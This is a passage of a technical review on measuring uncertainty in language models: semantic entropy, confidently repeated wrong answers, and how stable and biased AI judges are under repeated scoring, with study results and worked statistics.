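A new question of the same kind with an entropy of 0.7 bits then has an estimated 60% chance of a right answer. With so few questions, the estimates have margins of error of about 6, 12 and 13 percentage points. Isotonic regression is one way to set the bands from the data instead. It finds the best-fitting step function that never rises as entropy increases. Checking the result of either method requires a separate set of labelled questions.

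This conversion can correct overconfidence, but it cannot add information about which answers are wrong. For the unanimous model, every question has an entropy of 0, so the table has one row and every answer gets a probability of 60%. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. More generally, converting entropy to probability with a curve that steadily falls as entropy rises leaves the AUROC unchanged.

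Changing the temperature before sampling can improve both properties, because the new answers may rank the questions differently. Lamb and colleagues chose a single temperature for each model by training on questions with reference answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC of semantic entropy, computed from counts, was:

| Question set | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
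| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

The fitted temperature also improved calibration on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where calibration had been poor. A more complicated method that chose a separate temperature for each token did worse on all three datasets. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on filler words that don't affect an answer's meaning. With the fitted temperature on SQuAD, entropy predicted errors in the most common answer better than errors in a separate greedy answer (AUROC 0.780 versus 0.707).

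An entropy threshold chosen on one set of questions may fail on another, even if entropy separates right from wrong answers equally well on both. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that an answer is right from how often it appears. The same rule works for entropy. If a is the model's overall accuracy, and r and w are the shares of right and wrong answers with entropy below the threshold, then

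chance of being right below the threshold = a r / (a r + (1 − a) w)

Suppose 60% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones have an entropy below 0.5 bits. On easy questions, where the model is right 80% of the time, an answer with entropy below 0.5 bits has a 92% chance of being right. On hard questions, where the model is right 30% of the time, the chance is 56%. The AUROC can be identical on both sets, because it does not depend on the proportion of right answers.

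In practice, r and w also change. Ou and colleagues found that larger models had lower uncertainty scores on every method they tested, so a threshold set on a small model would flag fewer answers from a large one, whether or not fewer of them were wrong. Combining several signals does not necessarily help. Althoubi trained a combination of six confidence signals and found no benefit on kinds of questions outside the training data. A conversion table is therefore specific to the model, the prompt and the kind of question. It also depends on the temperature, the number of answers and the grouping rule, which all change the entropy values.

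Even within one question set, a single table can hide differences between subjects. If a model splits its answers 60/40 on every question, and its majority answer is right on 80% of the history questions and 40% of an equal number of law questions, it is calibrated overall. But its 60% confidence is 20 points too low for history and 20 points too high for law. Checking labeled answers separately for each subject would reveal these errors, but entropy would not, because it is 0.97 bits on every question.

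Some methods try to avoid labels by using the base model as a reference. *SupportCal* adjusts a post-trained model's temperature so that its confidence matches its base model's on suitable questions. This can help if the base model is calibrated and has been released, but many companies do not release their base models. Confirming that the base model is calibrated on a new kind of question still requires a labelled sample.

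## Wrong answers that a model repeats with certainty

A model can repeat an answer ten times because it has learned a fact or because it has learned a mistake, and the entropy is 0 in both cases. A longer run of identical replies is stronger evidence that the answer rarely varies, but it does not show how likely the answer is to be wrong.

Answers that a model gives unanimously are often wrong. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked two models each factual question several times. On some question sets, nearly half of the answers that never changed in meaning were wrong. The rate for each model can be inferred from the paper's precision-recall scores, which equal the share of right answers when all the answers have the same entropy. On CSQA, a set of Chinese questions, about 44% of the unanimous answers from Qwen3 8B were wrong, as were about 23% of those from ERNIE 21B,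 a Baidu model. On TriviaQA, the figures were 25% and 14%.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can make such errors even on questions it has just answered correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

They first tested what each model knew. They asked each question after three solved examples, took one greedy answer and five answers at a temperature of 0.5, and counted the answer as known only if all six matched the reference. This test is fairly loose because, by the same calculation as for identical ratings, five matching samples are compatible with up to a 45% chance of a different answer.

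The researchers then asked the known questions again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob face a hard test, Bob needs only half marks to pass, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes. Both prompts had one solved example instead of three, and this alone may have caused some errors. The researchers counted the greedy answer as an error if it did not match the reference. Removing near misses such as synonyms eliminated 10% to 45% of the apparent errors. After that, the base version of Mistral 7B still got 3.5% of its known trivia questions and 10.7% of its known Natural Questions wrong with the child prompt.

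The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most probable token's, and by the semantic entropy of ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1. To separate certain from uncertain answers on each measure, they took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the threshold that minimised the total of certain wrong answers and uncertain right ones. Right answers far outnumber wrong ones, so using equal numbers made the threshold stricter than the natural mix would have.

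Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Each share is for a single measure, so these figures don't show how many errors had both a high probability and a low semantic entropy, though some clearly did. For example, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered hydrogen chloride when asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, but with the child prompt it answered hydrogen gas, with a first-token probability of 0.98 and a semantic entropy of 0.

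The threshold for calling an answer "certain" can be low. For the base version of Mistral 7B, it was a first-token probability of about 0.5, and at that probability the model may well give a different answer next time. The post-trained version is a clearer example of wrong answers given with certainty, because about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

The reference answers also cause some defensible answers to be counted as wrong, including at least two of the six certain "errors" that the researchers print as examples. When asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, one model changed its answer from June Lockhart to Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake. Another changed from "biodiversity" to "species richness" as the measure of how many species live in an area, and species richness is the standard term. Marking such answers wrong inflates the share of certain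 errors, because a model is often consistent when its answer is right.

Simhi and colleagues also checked whether high-certainty errors were just noise. They compared the questions that produced these errors under the child prompt and under the Alice and Bob prompt, dividing the number of questions in both sets by the number in either. With certainty defined by semantic entropy, this overlap was 7% to 27%, compared with 3% to 11% for errors picked at random. The same questions therefore tend to produce high-certainty errors under both prompts. But part of this tendency applies to errors in general. When the researchers defined certainty by probability instead, the least certain errors also overlapped more than random ones, though less than the most certain errors did.

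### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

In a follow-up, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorted errors into four types:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model can give the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model cannot give the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Entropy can flag only the errors in the right-hand column. The follow-up focuses on certainty misalignment, so it does not estimate how many errors come from false beliefs that persist however the question is asked.

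In the knowledge test, three base models answered 65% to 67% of the TriviaQA questions correctly in all six attempts and 29% to 32% in none, which left few in between. To produce errors on the known questions, the researchers used a wider range of prompts, including some that asked for accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but answered the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model and prompt.

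The researchers tested the distinction between knowledge and ignorance by changing the models' hidden states. They averaged the hidden states for right answers and for wrong answers, then added the difference to each model's state while it answered. This adds no new facts, so it should mainly help where the model already encodes the right answer. On TriviaQA, the change corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the other errors. The gap supports the classification on average, although most errors on known questions remained.

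Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain. The table gives the shares for four of the models:

| Model | TriviaQA, by probability | TriviaQA, by semantic entropy | Natural Questions, by probability | Natural Questions, by semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 18% | 11% | 40% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 22% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 27% | 15% | 30% | 20% |
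| Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | 25% | 21% | 29% | 24% |

Wrong answers with low semantic entropy are rare on questions a model knows. With realistic prompts, the base version of Mistral 7B got about 5% of known trivia questions wrong, and 11% of those errors had low semantic entropy, or roughly one known question in 180. For Natural Questions, the rate was about one in 55. These errors matter because someone who treats low entropy as a sign of reliability would trust them.

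The main results used ten answers at a temperature of 1. The follow-up reports similar results at 0.5. In the earlier paper, even more of Mistral's errors counted as certain at 0.5, as one would expect. Model size also made little difference. Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9B version, or slightly more so.

### Misconceptions in the training text

Some mistakes, such as common misconceptions, occur even with ordinary prompts. TruthfulQA tests for these misconceptions with questions such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds.

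Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, sampled five answers to each TruthfulQA question and grouped them by mutual entailment. The mean semantic entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, both close to 0 (five different answers would give 1.61 nats, or 2.32 bits). The gap of 0.055 is smaller than the standard deviation in either group (0.089 for right answers and 0.142 for wrong ones). The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by entropy was only 0.58. Across four models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2 7B, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.60.

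A model repeats common misconceptions because a model trained to predict text learns what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose 90% of the texts that answer a question repeat a myth and 10% correct it. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the myth 90% of the time, and its answers will have an entropy of 0.47 bits. The entropy would be the same if 90% of the texts were right and 10% repeated the myth.

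The sampling settings probably reduced the entropy further. Cho and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. If the myth is a one-token answer, this temperature raises its probability from 90% to 96%, and the cut-off then removes the correct answer, so all five samples repeat the myth. Sampling at a temperature of 1 without the cut-off would have produced somewhat more variation, though not necessarily a better AUROC.

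### How often all ten answers agree

Among questions with an entropy of 0, right and wrong answers always tie, so the AUROC is necessarily 0.5. Researchers still have to measure how common such questions are.

A high share of zero-entropy questions limits how well entropy can separate right answers from wrong ones across the whole set. If these questions are equally common among right and wrong answers, and entropy ranks the remaining questions perfectly, the overall AUROC is 0.92 when 8% of questions have zero entropy, 0.68 when 40% do, and 0.52 when 79% do. In practice, unanimity is often more common among right answers, which makes the AUROC higher than this calculation suggests.

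Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, had the post-trained Qwen3 14B answer 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times each at a temperature of 1. All ten answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions with one grouping method and on 79% with another. With the first method, the rate rose only slightly with fewer answers, to 42% with five and 46% with three. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 also had a limited effect, lowering the rate from 42% to 38% on 50 questions with five answers each.

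Liu attributes the lack of variety to post-training. To test this, he compared several models on the first 200 questions, using the grouping method that had given the lower figure:

| Model | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 5.5% | 7.27 |
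| Zephyr 7B, post-trained | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Tulu 3 8B, post-trained | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The contrast between the two Qwen models is large, and numerical precision can't explain it because both ran at the same precision. But the other post-trained models had single-group rates of only 0.5% to 5.5%. Post-training can remove most of the variety from a model's answers, but it usually did not in these tests.

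It is also unclear which stage of post-training is responsible. The single-group rate rose from 0% in a Mistral base model to 1.5% after Zephyr's developers trained it to imitate example responses, and then to 4.0% after direct preference optimisation. Liu concludes that preference training is the main cause. In the Tulu 3 series, however, the average number of groups fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after imitation training, then rose to 9.31 after a final stage that combined preference training with reinforcement learning. Outside researchers cannot run the same test on Qwen3 14B, the model with the largest effect, because its developers have not released its intermediate versions.

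A low single-group rate doesn't make entropy useful. The base Qwen model averaged more than nine groups for ten answers, and its mean entropy was 3.11 bits out of a possible 3.32. Entropy does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones when it is close to the maximum for nearly every question. A single group isn't a sign of error, either. All ten answers to the question about watermelon seeds correctly said that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body.

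### How much the rates depend on grouping

The method behind the 40% figure compares answers by their letters rather than their meaning. It groups two answers together if they share at least 40% of the distinct adjacent letter pairs found in either answer. "It is safe to swim after eating" and "It is not safe to swim after eating" share about 90% of their letter pairs, so the method would group them together even though they contradict each other. It can also separate two answers that say the same thing in different words.

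The method behind the 79% figure merges answers with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that Datta and colleagues also used for grouping. Liu tried mutual entailment as well. On the first 200 questions, the single-group rates for the post-trained Qwen3 14B were:

| Grouping rule | Questions with a single group |
|---|---|
| Shared letter pairs | 28.5% |
| Mutual entailment, three different entailment models | 6% to 9% |
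| Embeddings, similarity of at least 0.70 | 95.5% |
| Embeddings, similarity of at least 0.85 | 71.5% |
| Embeddings, similarity of at least 0.95 | 18.0% |

The entailment rule probably separates some answers that differ only in detail, as it did with the BSkyB dates, so 6% to 9% may be too low. But embeddings can merge answers that conflict. When Liu checked 30 questions where embeddings had put all the answers in one group, on average only 19% of the answer pairs entailed each other.

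The comparison between model families is equally sensitive to how answers are grouped. When grouped by letter pairs, post-trained Mistral 7B's answers all fell into one group for 1.0% of questions. On 50 questions, that rate was 78% with one embedding model and 92% with another. The number of groups per question was almost uncorrelated between the two embedding models (0.03). Liu treats this as independent confirmation because both found high rates overall. The correlation could be low because most questions have one group under both models, but it gives no evidence that they identify the same questions.

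The single-group rate also varies with answer length. Liu cut answers off at 40 tokens in the main test. On 50 questions, the rate measured by letter pairs fell from 32% at that length to 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. Longer answers contain more details that can differ, so part of the decline may be unrelated to the main claim in each answer.

All the models in these tests had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form, and most of the evidence comes from TruthfulQA. A smaller test on WebQuestions, a set of questions from Google searches, gave a rate of 58% for Mistral with embeddings. None of the tests included the large commercial models that most people use. The tests provide strong evidence that one post-trained model gives far less varied answers than its base version, but much weaker evidence of how often current systems give unanimous answers.

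### Signals other than spread

Token entropy can differ between two questions even when all the sampled answers agree. On the single-group questions in the 790-question test, the average token entropy of one greedy answer had an AUROC of 0.603. On all the questions, its AUROC was 0.599, compared with 0.548 for entropy over the letter-pair groups. Token entropy takes very little compute because it needs only one answer and access to token probabilities.

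The gain is small and inconsistent across subjects. In about half of TruthfulQA's categories, wrong answers tended to have lower token entropy than right ones. In a separate check on factual questions, adding token entropy did not significantly improve predictions based on answer length alone. Liu's labels add some noise because they came from a 3-billion-parameter model that agreed with the reference answers in 77% of the cases checked.

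Liu argues that the signal remains because preference training removes variety between answers but preserves much of the uncertainty about individual tokens. The Zephyr measurements fit this explanation poorly, since token entropy fell by 34% from the base model to the final version, while the entropy of the grouped answers fell by only 13%. The explanation may still hold for Qwen3, where the loss of variety was much larger, but Liu did not measure token entropy in both versions of that model.

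Ma and colleagues designed Semantic Energy for questions on which all the answers agree. It uses the raw scores that a model assigns to tokens before the software converts them to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores. Scores of 12 and 10 for two candidate tokens give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 4 and 2. Ma and colleagues treat the higher pair of scores as a sign that the model has had more training on similar material.

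To calculate Semantic Energy, they sample several answers and group them by meaning as usual. The energy of a group is then

E = −(1/n) Σ s, summed over the answers in the group

where s is the average raw score of the tokens in an answer and n is the total number of answers. Lower energy means higher confidence. If five answers all have an average score of 20 and the same meaning, the energy is −20. If only three of them share that meaning, their group has an energy of −12. The measure therefore still responds to disagreement, but it can also distinguish two questions with unanimous answers.

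| Model | Question set | Semantic entropy, all questions (AUROC) | Semantic Energy, all questions (AUROC) | Semantic Energy, single-group questions (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE 21B | CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE 21B | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

On single-group questions, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.5, so 0.59 to 0.67 is an improvement, but many wrong answers repeated with certainty would still pass. Besides repeated samples, the method needs raw scores, which many commercial services do not provide. It also has a theoretical weakness, because adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training on text doesn't directly correct the overall level of the scores. Whether that level reflects knowledge has to be tested for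 each model.

The largest gains come from using a model's internal states. Cho and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states a model produces as it reads right and wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, it scored 0.80 to 0.94 on the same four models where semantic entropy had scored 0.55 to 0.60. A simpler rule worked about as well on most of the models they compared. It reduces the hidden states to a few dimensions and checks whether a new answer lies closer to the average for right answers or for wrong ones. On GPT-2, this rule reached 90% of its full AUROC with 25 labelled answers.

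These classifiers have to learn from answers labeled right or wrong. Cho and colleagues found that classifiers trained to predict semantic entropy did not separate right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues, like entropy itself, would miss wrong answers that a model repeats consistently.

Classifiers that use a model's internal states require access to those states and labelled examples of the right kind. Classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for post-trained models. The advantage largely disappeared on ordinary questions, because asking Qwen2 7B whether an answer was true already scored 0.93 to 0.95. The researchers supplied the answers, so the results do not show how well the method detects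 errors in text that the model writes freely.

The follow-up by Simhi and colleagues tested internal classifiers on models' high-certainty errors on known questions. The classifiers caught more of these errors than methods that rely on variation between samples or on special prompts, partly because the researchers had chosen the errors for their high certainty. Increasing the proportion of high-certainty errors in the training data to 65% improved on the existing methods by a further 1 to 5 percentage points, but many errors remained.

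### Errors that entropy was not designed to catch

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors and excluded consistent mistakes from the start, so a low AUROC on TruthfulQA does not contradict their claims. But someone who receives ten identical answers still cannot tell whether they are seeing a consistent mistake, which entropy is not designed to detect.

The errors that Simhi and colleagues studied hardly change when the model answers the same prompt again, but they do change when the prompt is reworded. If Llama answers "polar bear" every time with one prompt and "Arctic fox" every time with another, the answers to each prompt have an entropy of 0, but pooling equal numbers of both gives an entropy of 1 bit. Asking a question in several ways could therefore expose some errors that a model repeats with certainty even though it can answer correctly. This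 is less likely to help with a misconception that dominates the training text, because the model may repeat it whatever the wording.

Liu suggests sampling ten answers to each question in a set and distrusting entropy if all ten fall into a single group for more than 5% of the questions. This rule is too strict for a model that is both consistent and accurate, because its answers would often agree because they are correct. The error rate among unanimous answers is more informative, but measuring it requires questions with known answers, as does converting entropy to a probability.

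## AI judges scoring the same work many times

Companies and researchers use AI judges to rank chatbots and choose training data, and they often ask for only one verdict on each item. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested how stable such verdicts are. The experiment used 29 tasks in ten categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics. Each task had one answer by GPT-4o-mini and one by the larger GPT-4o. The judges were two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from 2025, running at a temperature of 1. Each judge compared every pair of answers 50 times, replying "A", "B" or "tie". It also scored every answer 50 times from 1 to 10, without seeing the other answer.

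### Flip rate and outcome entropy

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict / total number of verdicts)

The outcome entropy is the Shannon entropy of the shares of the verdicts A, B and tie, with a maximum of 1.58 bits. If a judge chooses A 43 times and B seven times, the flip rate is 14% and the entropy is 0.58 bits. The flip rate, like the share of the most common answer, determines the entropy only when the judge gives at most two of the three verdicts.

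| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Tasks with no flips | 11 of 29 | 14 of 29 |

The means are well above the medians because most tasks had few or no flips, while a few were close to a coin toss. The paper's summary lists 8 and 10 tasks with no flips, but its task-by-task results show 11 and 14. Flip rates were below 5% for knowledge and role-play, but averaged 39% for coding with GPT-4o-mini and 32% for reasoning with GPT-4.1-mini.

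The task-by-task flip rates imply that each judge's verdicts have an average entropy of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 bits, and that two runs of the same judge would disagree about 18% to 20% of the time. This disagreement rate is higher than the mean flip rate because either run may depart from the majority.

Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for pairs with a clear winner. Yagubyan's judges are also older models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four newer judges ten times each at a temperature of 0. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yagubyan's judges had flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% at the same temperature, so newer judges are not always steadier, although the two studies compared different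 answers.

Unstable verdicts affect rankings less when the rankings are based on many prompts. When Ayyagari used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rank ten models, the order was the same in all ten runs. With the less stable Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five models differed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

### Votes needed for a stable verdict

A majority vote over several runs is more stable than a single run. Yagubyan drew random samples from each set of 50 votes and checked how often their majority matched the 50-vote verdict. On average, one vote matched it 86.6% of the time, and it took three votes to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. The 14 tasks with an average flip rate below 10% needed only three votes to reach 95%. The other 15 tasks needed 15 votes to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%.

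The number of votes needed for a reliable majority rises steeply as a judge's preference approaches an even split. If a judge chooses A in 80% of runs, A wins a seven-vote majority 97% of the time. If it chooses A in 54% of runs, it takes about 420 votes for A to win the majority 95% of the time. On two of Yagubyan's tasks, GPT-4o-mini split 54% to 46%, or 27 votes to 23 out of 50. A judge that slightly prefers the other answer could easily produce that split, so it would be more accurate to call the result undecided.

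Extra votes also can't remove an error that affects every vote. Yagubyan reworded the instructions for ten tasks, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (ten tasks with two judges). Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each majority came from only 20 votes.

### Why verdicts vary when average scores barely differ

The two answers to a task had nearly the same average score, with a mean gap of 0.19 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 0.36 when GPT-4.1-mini was. Neither judge scored one model's answers significantly higher overall. But in a direct comparison, even a slight preference can decide the winner. The judges could have declared a tie, but a tie was the most common verdict on only three tasks, all with GPT-4.1-mini. When two answers are close, a small random change in the judge's assessment can reverse the verdict while barely changing the average scores.

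A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so if a verdict were just a comparison of two such scores, their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.85. The weaker answer would then win about 41% of the time with a true gap of 0.19 points, and 34% with a gap of 0.36.

The actual flip rates were much lower than this, so the verdicts must depend on something that the scores don't capture. A judge given both answers together may detect differences too small to change a score of 9. It may also respond consistently to something irrelevant, such as the style of one answer. Yagubyan argues that comparisons exaggerate differences in quality. That is plausible for tasks with an almost even split, but a judge that chooses the same answer 50 times has a stable preference, whether or not that preference reflects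 quality.

Scores near the top of a scale also leave little room to separate good answers. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, a Llama 3 70B judge gave the same score to both responses in about 42% of pairs on a five-point scale and 27% on a ten-point scale. A judge's scores can also contradict its direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues measured this inconsistency at 23% for a Llama 3.1 70B judge, counting cases in which the lower-scored response won the comparison.

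### How answer order affects entropy

Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers in each comparison. This stops position bias, a judge's preference for the first or second answer shown, from favouring the same answer every time. But it can also increase the measured entropy. A judge that always chooses the first answer shown will choose each answer about half the time, giving an entropy of about 1 bit, even though the order fully determines its verdict. With a fixed order, its entropy would be 0.

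A researcher who records the order of the answers can use the identity for pooled entropy to separate the effect of position from the variation within each order. Suppose a judge chooses the first answer 80% of the time, whatever the answers are, and sees both orders equally often. Its entropy is 0.72 bits within each order and 1 bit when the orders are pooled, so 0.28 bits are due to position.

Yagubyan's paper uses "A" in two ways, so it is unclear how much position bias contributed to the results. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was A on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first answer shown. But elsewhere the paper defines A as the answer written by GPT-4o-mini. The second meaning fits the data better. Both judges chose A all 50 times on five tasks and B all 50 times on another. If the letters referred to position, both judges would have had to ignore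 the content on all six tasks and switch to the opposite position on the same one.

If A means GPT-4o-mini's answer, the 21 majorities are not evidence of position bias. They could reflect the judge's preference for its own writing, or GPT-4o-mini's answers could be better. Position bias also can't have affected the verdicts on tasks with an entropy of 0, but it may account for some of the entropy on the others.

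Showing each pair in both orders tests more directly whether position affects a judge's choice. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries this way and had to pick a winner each time. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times, and so changed its preferred summary, for 24% of pairs, the lowest rate of the four judges. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, at 53%.

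Some of those changes might have happened without the swap. On multiple-choice questions, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering the options changed the answers of two commercial models about as often as asking the same question again. A fair test therefore compares how often answers change between two runs in the same order and between two runs in different orders. *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, likewise measured stability under repetition separately from consistency across positions.

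A judge can have a strong position bias and still be highly repeatable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at a temperature of 0 and defined position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by one position. This bias was 19 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of 4 points.

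Position bias can also depend on the task. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and chose the second position in 794 of them. The same model had the lowest flip rate of the four judges in Ayyagari's study.

### Intraclass correlation and kappa

Studies of human raters usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC) or kappa, and many studies of AI judges have adopted these statistics. The ICC is for numerical scores. In its simplest form, it is

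ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

Variance within items is the variation among repeated scores for the same item. An ICC of 1 means each item gets the same score every time. In Yagubyan's experiment, the ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. With both judges combined, 55% of the variance was between items and 45% within them.

Entropy describes one item at a time, but the ICC also depends on how much the items differ. Most of Yagubyan's answers scored above 9, so the standard deviation between answers was only about 0.67 points, compared with 0.6 among repeated scores of the same answer. If the standard deviation between answers were 2 points and the noise stayed the same, the ICC would be 0.92.

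Kappa is for categories, such as A, B and tie:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two verdicts would match if each were drawn at random from the overall frequencies. Fleiss' kappa extends this idea to more than two raters, and researchers can use it for repeated runs by treating each run as a rater.

Kappa can be low even when most replies fall into one category. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) had two models write the next question for 100 excerpts from interviews with children, 30 times each. The models wrote questions rather than judging them, but the same statistics apply to repeated ratings. The researchers used GPT-4 and keyword rules to sort the questions into six types, such as open invitations to talk and yes-or-no questions.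 For Llama 2, 75% to 77% of the questions for a typical excerpt were of one type, and the median entropy was about 0.6 nats (0.87 bits), or 1.8 effective categories. The agreement coefficients were only 0.10 to 0.18 across models and prompts.

Both results can hold because Llama 2 asked the same type of question about most excerpts. With the first set of instructions, 74% of all its questions were of the type that mainly invites a yes or no, and 16% asked for particular details. From the overall frequencies, two of its questions would match in type 58.4% of the time by chance. Suppose that 76% of the questions for each excerpt are of one type and 24% of another, which gives an entropy of 0.55 nats. Two questions for the same excerpt then match 63.5% of the time, and

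κ = (0.635 − 0.584) / (1 − 0.584) = 0.12

The entropy is fairly low because the questions for each excerpt are similar. Kappa is low because knowing the excerpt barely helps predict the type of question. (Kappa is undefined for a judge that always gives the same label.) However, the models could see their earlier questions in the conversation, so the 30 questions were not simple repeats of one prompt.

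The ICC and kappa can also differ widely for the same ratings. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models use a six-part rubric to score 122 patient summaries written by medical students. Each model scored every summary five times at a temperature of 0. When the prompt included no worked examples or request to reason step by step, Mistral 7B had an ICC of 0.88 but a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32.

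This gap arises partly because kappa counts only exact matches, while the ICC gives credit for near misses. The ICC also measured the reliability of the average of all five runs, which is more stable than a single run. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an ICC of 0.88 for the average corresponds to about 0.59 for one run. Stadler and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects a systematic difference between the models' scale and the experts', but neither statistic used the experts' scores.

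A reliability coefficient can depend mostly on the set of items rather than on the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. On the 180 answers with usable output, 4.7% of its marks were wrong. Zhu also calculated KR-20, which measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for error-free marks, so the low value is not evidence that the judge was unreliable.

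In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. KR-20 does not use repeated runs, but the ICC similarly depends on how much the items vary. Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects a point.

### Disagreement across a panel of judges

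On one of Yagubyan's tasks, GPT-4o-mini chose A in all 50 runs and GPT-4.1-mini chose B in 45 of 50. Running only one of these judges repeatedly would not have revealed the disagreement. The two judges had the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 tasks, with a kappa of 0.51.

Vote entropy and predictive entropy are two common measures of disagreement across a panel. Vote entropy is the entropy of the judges' votes, which is 0.72 bits if four of five choose A over B. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average probabilities that the judges give to A and B. If four judges give A a probability of 0.6 and the fifth gives it 0.4, the average for A is 0.56 and the predictive entropy is 0.99 bits. If four give it 0.99 and the fifth 0.01, the predictive entropy is 0.73 bits. Vote entropy is 0.72 bits in both cases because the votes are four to one.

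Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested how well these measures predict which majority verdicts are wrong, using panels of 5 to 17 judges. They also tested three alternatives:

- Dawid–Skene entropy takes account of each judge's estimated error rate.
- Average judge uncertainty measures how unsure the judges are individually.
- SCUR, the researchers' own method, combines the panel's uncertainty with how far each judge departs from what the others' verdicts predict. Where the data allow, it also includes how much the probabilities change when the order of the answers or the rubric changes.

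The AUROC values were:

| Test set | Vote entropy | Predictive entropy | Dawid–Skene | Average judge uncertainty | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.673 | 0.647 | 0.696 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 0.667 | 0.728 | 0.674 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
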